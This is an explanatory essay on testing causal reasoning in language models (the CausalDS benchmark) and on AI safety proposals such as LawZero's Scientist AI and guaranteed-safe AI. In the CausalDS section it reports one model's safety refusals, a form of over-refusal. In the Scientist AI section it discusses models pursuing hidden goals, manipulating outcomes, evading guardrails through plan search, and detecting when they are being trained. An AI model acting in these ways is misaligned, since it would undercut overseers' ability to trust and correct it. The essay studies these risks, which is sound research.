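Language models are trained on text about many systems, which makes their knowledge of causes hard to test. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gave a name to the sceptical view that models may only be repeating causal claims from that text. A model that says smoking causes lung cancer, for example, may be repeating a sentence it was trained on. Correct answers about well-known causes are therefore poor evidence that a model could reason about a new one.

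A fair test therefore needs causal systems that nobody has written about. Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026), in *CausalDS*, built a program that invents them:

1. The program draws a causal graph by combining small patterns, such as a chain of causes or a pair of variables with a confounder.
2. A language model gives the variables realistic names and writes a story that describes how they affect one another. Automatic checks compare the names and the story with the graph.
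3. The program adds equations to make a structural causal model and generates a table of data from it.
4. In harder versions, it hides some important variables and supplies several noisy measurements of each, with the true values for only a few rows.

In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate. Irrigation increases soil erosion, but the soil's unmeasured permeability influences both the decision to irrigate and the erosion. The language model being tested receives the story and the table, but not the graph, the equations or the correct answers.

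The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels. Some require ordinary predictions. Others require the average effect of an intervention, or the variables an analyst should not adjust for. The counterfactual questions include the effect of a treatment on the people who received it, and how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable. A model fails an item if it gives a number when the graph does not determine the answer, or if it declines a question it could have answered.

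Leban and colleagues tested twelve models three times each. The realistic exam had 100 questions, in a mix based on real data sets. The hard exam had 200 questions and used much noisier measurements. The table shows seven of the models. "Passed" is the share of right-or-wrong items a model passed, including decisions about whether to answer. "Error" is the typical numerical error, adjusted for the scale of the quantity, and "overall" combines all the kinds of question. Lower is better for "error" and "overall".

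| Model | Realistic: overall | Passed | Error | Hard: overall | Passed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.21 | 96.1% | 0.084 | 0.73 | 90.4% | 0.155 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.27 | 72.8% | 0.080 | 0.56 | 73.0% | 0.121 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.28 | 73.5% | 0.149 | 0.64 | 83.9% | 0.140 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.29 | 68.6% | 0.103 | 0.63 | 85.4% | 0.125 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35 | 81.4% | 0.186 | 1.14 | 65.2% | 0.275 |
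| GPT-5.5 | 0.56 | 81.0% | 0.223 | 1.42 | 69.0% | 0.437 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.66 | 59.2% | 0.267 | 1.59 | 47.4% | 1.022 |

GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the right-or-wrong items on the realistic exam. Claude Opus 4.8 had the next-highest pass rate, 81.4%, and GLM 5.3, which ranked second overall, passed 72.8%. The exam had only about 34 such items, so Astra typically missed one or two. Claude Fable 5.1 scored low partly because its safety refusals counted as failures. The researchers removed stories that triggered refusals before the hard exam, and Fable had the second-highest pass rate there.

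On the hard exam, GPT-6 Astra again passed the most items but came fourth overall, mainly because of the ranges it gave for its estimates. Every model had this weakness. A range given as 95% likely to contain the true value should miss it one time in twenty, but the models' ranges missed more often. In most of the misses, the estimate was good but the range was too narrow.

All twelve models could work out the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning mistake was to claim that the graph determined an effect when it did not, usually in stories like the one about irrigation. The subsidy in that story is an instrument, because it influences erosion only through irrigation. Economists often use instruments to estimate effects, but this requires assumptions beyond the graph. Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but declined only about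 half of the unanswerable ones.

### What CausalDS measures

The results count against the parrot argument, at least for the best models. The models could not have memorised the answers, because the program had just generated the systems. Leban and colleagues also changed the stories and variable names while keeping the rest the same, and the results stayed stable. When GPT-6 Astra answered a set of 45 questions ten times, its success on the right-or-wrong items hardly varied, whereas GLM 5.3 often passed an item on one attempt and failed it on another.

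But the test does not isolate the network, because each model could write and run programs and needed them to estimate effects from a table. If a language model with Python counts as a hybrid, these are scores for hybrids. The network still had to choose the calculation, which is the part that matters most for premise 1, and it was not given a causal graph.

However, the stories include causal information, such as that permeable soil reduces erosion. CausalDS therefore tests whether models can use such information, not whether they can discover it from data alone. The ability to use it is enough for much practical work, because analysts often start with a description of how something operates.

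Two other tests, CausalGame and CausaLab, place a model in a simulated setting where it has to discover the causal relations for itself. Leban and colleagues describe both but give no scores. In CausaLab, the model can carry out a limited number of interventions and must then predict new results and recover the mechanism. Success there would show that a model can find causal structure by experimenting, without a graph from an expert, but not that a network can do the same from passively collected records.

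## The Scientist AI proposal

Scientist AI is the most developed attempt to make advanced AI safe by having a network reason through explicit hypotheses. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero received $40 million in initial funding from philanthropists. Bengio also co-wrote the paper with the umbrella example. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the research plan, which Bengio later summarised to 80,000 Hours by saying that "if we can bake honesty into AI, we can get safety".

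Language models first learn to continue human text, much of it by people who are pursuing goals, flattering each other or lying. Companies then reward the answers that people approve of. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that both steps can produce "implicit agency", the pursuit of goals that no designer specified. Scientist AI is instead supposed to estimate only how likely statements are to be true.

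### How the design works

The design has four stages:

1. **Rewriting the data.** A program marks each record as either a fact or a "communication act", meaning that somebody said something. "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" becomes "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward", which is true although the claim inside it is false. Only direct measurements, the results of running code and proven theorems count as facts.
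2. **Training the Predictor.** A network learns to take a statement, such as "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", and return the probability that it is true.
3. **Reasoning in steps.** For harder questions, another trained model, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements in ordinary language, such as a causal hypothesis or a sketch of a proof. The Predictor estimates how likely each one is and how likely the answer is if it holds. The system then averages over several proposals.
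4. **Checking before release.** Ordinary code, called the Scaffold, asks the Predictor how much releasing the answer would raise the risk of harm. If the increase reaches a set threshold, the Scaffold withholds the answer.

The Predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior. Calculating it means giving every hypothesis a starting probability, then raising or lowering that probability according to how well the hypothesis explains the data. The hypotheses are structural causal models, written as computer programs because there are far too many variables to list, and nobody draws their causal graphs by hand. Shorter programs start with higher probabilities.

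Whenever a source makes a claim, the Explainer must also generate the claim itself as a possible fact. This trains the Predictor to estimate whether claims are true, even in fields where almost all records are only reports of what somebody said.

### A probability from two hypotheses

Suppose a survey has found that people who take a supplement catch fewer colds. The Explainer proposes two causal hypotheses, and the Predictor assigns these probabilities:

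| | The supplement prevents colds | It does nothing, but healthier people take it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability before the survey | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Chance that a survey finds fewer colds | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance that a randomised trial finds fewer colds | 0.8 | 0.05 |

By Bayes' rule, the survey raises the probability that the supplement works to:

(0.25 × 0.8) / (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.4) = 0.4

The probability that a randomised trial would find fewer colds is the average over both hypotheses:

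0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.35

For a second survey of the same kind, it is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.56. The two answers differ because only the trial is an intervention.

Now suppose that a thousand articles report that the supplement prevents colds, all based on the same survey. The articles are equally likely under either hypothesis, so the probability should stay at 0.4. A language model trained to continue text would become more likely to write that the supplement works.

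The Predictor can also answer the question about the trial directly, without using the hypotheses. If the direct answer is 0.7, it contradicts the earlier answer of 0.35 based on the hypotheses, and training penalises such inconsistencies.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

LawZero expects the design to generalise better than today's models, produce readable reasoning and be safe. A system could achieve any one of these without the others.

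The argument that a Scientist AI would generalise better depends on causal mechanisms being invariant, which Bengio and colleagues build into their requirements. They also assume that hypotheses about the world will explain the data better than hypotheses about what people say, because one fact can explain many reports. The weak results for causal features in Nastl and Hardt's sixteen tasks do not count against the generalisation argument, since a Bayesian predictor can still use high blood pressure to predict diabetes while knowing that high blood pressure is an effect of diabetes.

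But the design can't recover causal information that the data lack. In the two-lamp example, a Bayesian predictor that starts with equal probabilities for both models will keep them equal, however many observations it receives. It will therefore assign a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 to lamp Y being on if somebody switches on lamp X. This reflects the predictor's uncertainty, but it is wrong in both models, where the correct values are 1 and 0.5.

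The claim that the reasoning is readable depends on the Explainer's use of ordinary sentences. Each hidden variable has a name from the start, unlike the factors that causal representation learning recovers. A reader can dispute "healthier people take the supplement" without knowing anything about the network. The name may not match what the network has learned, however.

The safety claim depends mainly on how training works. LawZero requires "consequence-invariance", which means that training must not reward or select a Predictor for what happens after people use its answers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates the risk with a footballer who predicts that his team will lose, then plays badly to make the prediction come true. A company would break the rule even by keeping one version of a model because its answers had pleased customers.

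Causal hypotheses matter for safety mostly in the final check. Past records could mislead a guardrail just as the hospital table misleads a reader. If most withheld answers were withheld from people planning harm, more harm may follow withheld answers than released ones. A predictor that learned only this correlation would rate withholding as dangerous. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat each release as an intervention, and the guardrail compares the risk under do(release) with the risk under do(withhold).

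### The July 2026 safety case

Even if its training target is honest, a network is imperfect until it reaches that target, and some imperfect networks might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with always withholding answers. Their theorem bounds the probability of getting one at any point in training:

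P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

The definitions of R and C group all possible Predictors into narrow bands by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, when the connection strengths are random. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a band. After training, the share in every band is therefore at most C × R, and so is the average over all bands. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability of a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million.

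The argument therefore depends on R and C, and nobody has calculated either for a real system. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of Predictors making all of them would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000. They argue that C is small because nothing in training rewards dangerous behaviour, so training could favour it only by accident.

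Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the independence in this example is unrealistic, and the theorem does not assume it. A network uses the same connections for every question, so one fault can cause thousands of matching mistakes without any hidden plan. For example, a network that had never learned how releasing an answer affects the world would estimate the same risk for releasing it as for withholding it, and its guardrail would let everything through. Bengio and colleagues require training to give real weight to questions about harm, which should correct that fault eventually.

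They also give a simpler result that does not depend on C or R. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the Bayesian posterior, so the system becomes safe if a guardrail based on the exact posterior would be safe. Whether that guardrail would be safe has to be checked separately, because many releases that are each acceptable could add up to a serious risk.

The safety case as a whole also assumes that:

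- the rewriting program labels the data properly, and nobody has chosen the data to cause harm;
- the training objective is lowest only at the Bayesian posterior;
- designers have specified the right harm;
- the data contain enough information to recognise the relevant dangers.

The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes, several Predictors interacting, or agents that people build on top of the Predictor. LawZero's press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), calls the chance of a dangerous system "extremely small" under clearly stated conditions, but the theorem gives no figure.

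### What experiments have shown

The safety paper reports no experiments. It specifies what the rewriting program must do but doesn't provide a finished one. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Deleu and colleagues as an early implementation of the Bayesian part. That method learns a probability distribution over causal graphs for a fixed list of variables, which is a far smaller problem than assigning probabilities to any statement in English.

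LawZero's research page lists one experimental study, which tests existing language models rather than Scientist AI. The researchers disturbed the internal activity of models with 8 to 32 billion parameters while the models read a particular sentence, then asked the models to identify that sentence. The models often answered perfectly. One of the disturbances, switching off some units at random, is also a common training technique, so a model that detects it might be able to tell when it is being trained. This finding is relevant to the risks LawZero wants to avoid, but it isn't evidence about whether LawZero's design works.

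The closest outside evidence on consistency comes from Potash (2026). *Latent Coherence* asked seven current models, none with LawZero's training, for a probability directly, then separately for the probabilities needed to calculate it through hidden possibilities, as in the supplement example. The two answers differed by an average of 0.08 on the log-odds scale for GPT-6.1 Sol, or about 1.5 percentage points, and by 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 had a gap of 0.37, which rose to 0.80 on questions that combined several linked claims and gave only verbal clues about the sources' reliability.

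The best ordinary models therefore already have much of the consistency that Scientist AI's training is meant to produce, at least on small problems where the question supplies the hypotheses. But consistent answers can still be inaccurate. GPT-6.1 Sol's direct answers were off by 0.34 on average, about four times the gap between its two answers. Potash also found that, within every model, larger inconsistencies tended to go with larger errors, so a guardrail could treat inconsistency as a warning even when nobody knows the right answer.

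LawZero has not shown at scale that it can rewrite the text used to train a large model, that a Predictor trained on the result matches a language model in ability, or that its guardrail catches more harm than existing monitors. It does not plan to start from an existing language model because that would bring in the habits it wants to avoid. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale. Be Giant reported in November that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

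### Objections and replies

A network might produce sensible sentences while its predictions depend on something else. Reasoning shortcuts in concept models show that a unit can represent something other than the concept it is named after. Bengio and colleagues reply that a statement in their system has to fit paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements from many sources, which constrains its meaning more than a few labelled digits would. The Explainer's statements also feed into the prediction, so an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should create inconsistencies that training penalises.

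This gives reason to expect improvement but doesn't guarantee it. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could contain beliefs it can't express in words, and that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting a model's knowledge. They argue that their theorem still applies, because hidden beliefs are dangerous only if they produce coordinated errors. Their argument therefore still depends on the unknown values of C and R.

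Another difficulty is that exact Bayesian calculation is usually infeasible. There are 29,281 possible causal graphs without loops for five variables and about 4 × 10^18 for ten, and Scientist AI has a variable for every statement. The Explainer makes the problem manageable by proposing only a few hypotheses, so the answer depends on which ones it proposes. In the supplement example, if it left out the hypothesis about healthier people, the calculated probability of a successful trial would be 0.8 instead of 0.35.

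Bengio and colleagues reply that their accuracy claims apply in the limit of infinite data and computation, and that a real system should use safety margins and withhold answers when too uncertain. Withholding answers keeps the system cautious but makes it less useful. They also argue that the rewritten data contain everything in the original text, so the Predictor should be able to match a language model with the same data and computation. They describe this as an engineering requirement that they have not tested.

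The hardest objection to answer is that a predictor used to choose actions becomes part of an agent. Someone could ask the Predictor which of a thousand plans is most likely to achieve a goal, then carry out that plan. The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the design would run into the same alignment failures as agentic AI. Bengio and colleagues accept that the whole system may be an agent, but they reply that its goals would be in code that people can read and audit, and that the Predictor would have no goals.

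Even without a planner, a system may have to choose between forecasts. Suppose that publishing a 90% chance that a bank will fail would start a run and make failure 90% likely, while publishing a 5% chance would keep depositors calm and make failure 5% likely. Both forecasts would be accurate once published, so the choice needs another criterion. Bengio and colleagues leave it to the Scaffold, which must follow explicit rules, such as preferring the less harmful forecast.

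Their reply answers the worry about hidden goals, but searching through plans creates another problem. If a planner tries thousands of plans and keeps the one that scores best and passes the guardrail, it will tend to find plans whose risks the Predictor has underestimated. The safety theorem does not cover this kind of search. The problem can arise even if the Predictor's mistakes are uncoordinated, because the search selects for them. It could also arise when Scientist AI monitors another company's agent, which is LawZero's first intended use.

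### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a related programme that aims for guarantees about what a system will do, whatever goals it may have. It has three parts:

- a **world model**, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a **safety specification**, which states what must not happen;
- a **verifier**, which provides a proof, or another quantitative guarantee, that the system meets the specification in the world model.

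For an insulin pump, the world model would describe how doses, meals and exercise change blood sugar. The specification might be that blood sugar never falls below a certain level, and the verifier would check the pump's program against every situation the model allows. If the model left out exercise, the proof could be valid and a patient's blood sugar could still fall too low after a run. Proof checkers in mathematics have a similar limitation, because they can confirm that a proof is valid even if the theorem was stated wrongly.

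Progress has been uneven. AI can now write very long formal proofs, which should help with the verifier, but a better verifier does not make the world model more accurate. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn world models that a program can formally analyse, and cites work on learning models with a measurable error. It presents this combination as a vision for future research. Yu's review *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate predictions alone do not show that a world model is safe, because errors in observation, memory or planning can also lead to unsafe decisions.

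Critics object that nobody can write an adequate model of a world that includes people, markets and other AI systems, or confirm that a learned one is adequate. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model has to cover only the effects that matter for the specification, and that where effects are uncertain it can allow for more outcomes than will really occur. It can also be a set of models or a probability distribution over them, which is close to what Scientist AI is meant to learn.

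This reply works for an insulin pump, where physiologists know roughly which effects matter. For a general-purpose assistant, a model that covered everything people might do with an answer would include possible disasters after almost any answer, so the verifier could approve very little. A narrower model would let the verifier approve more, but someone would have to justify each omission. As with the two lamps, past observations alone may not be enough to justify them.
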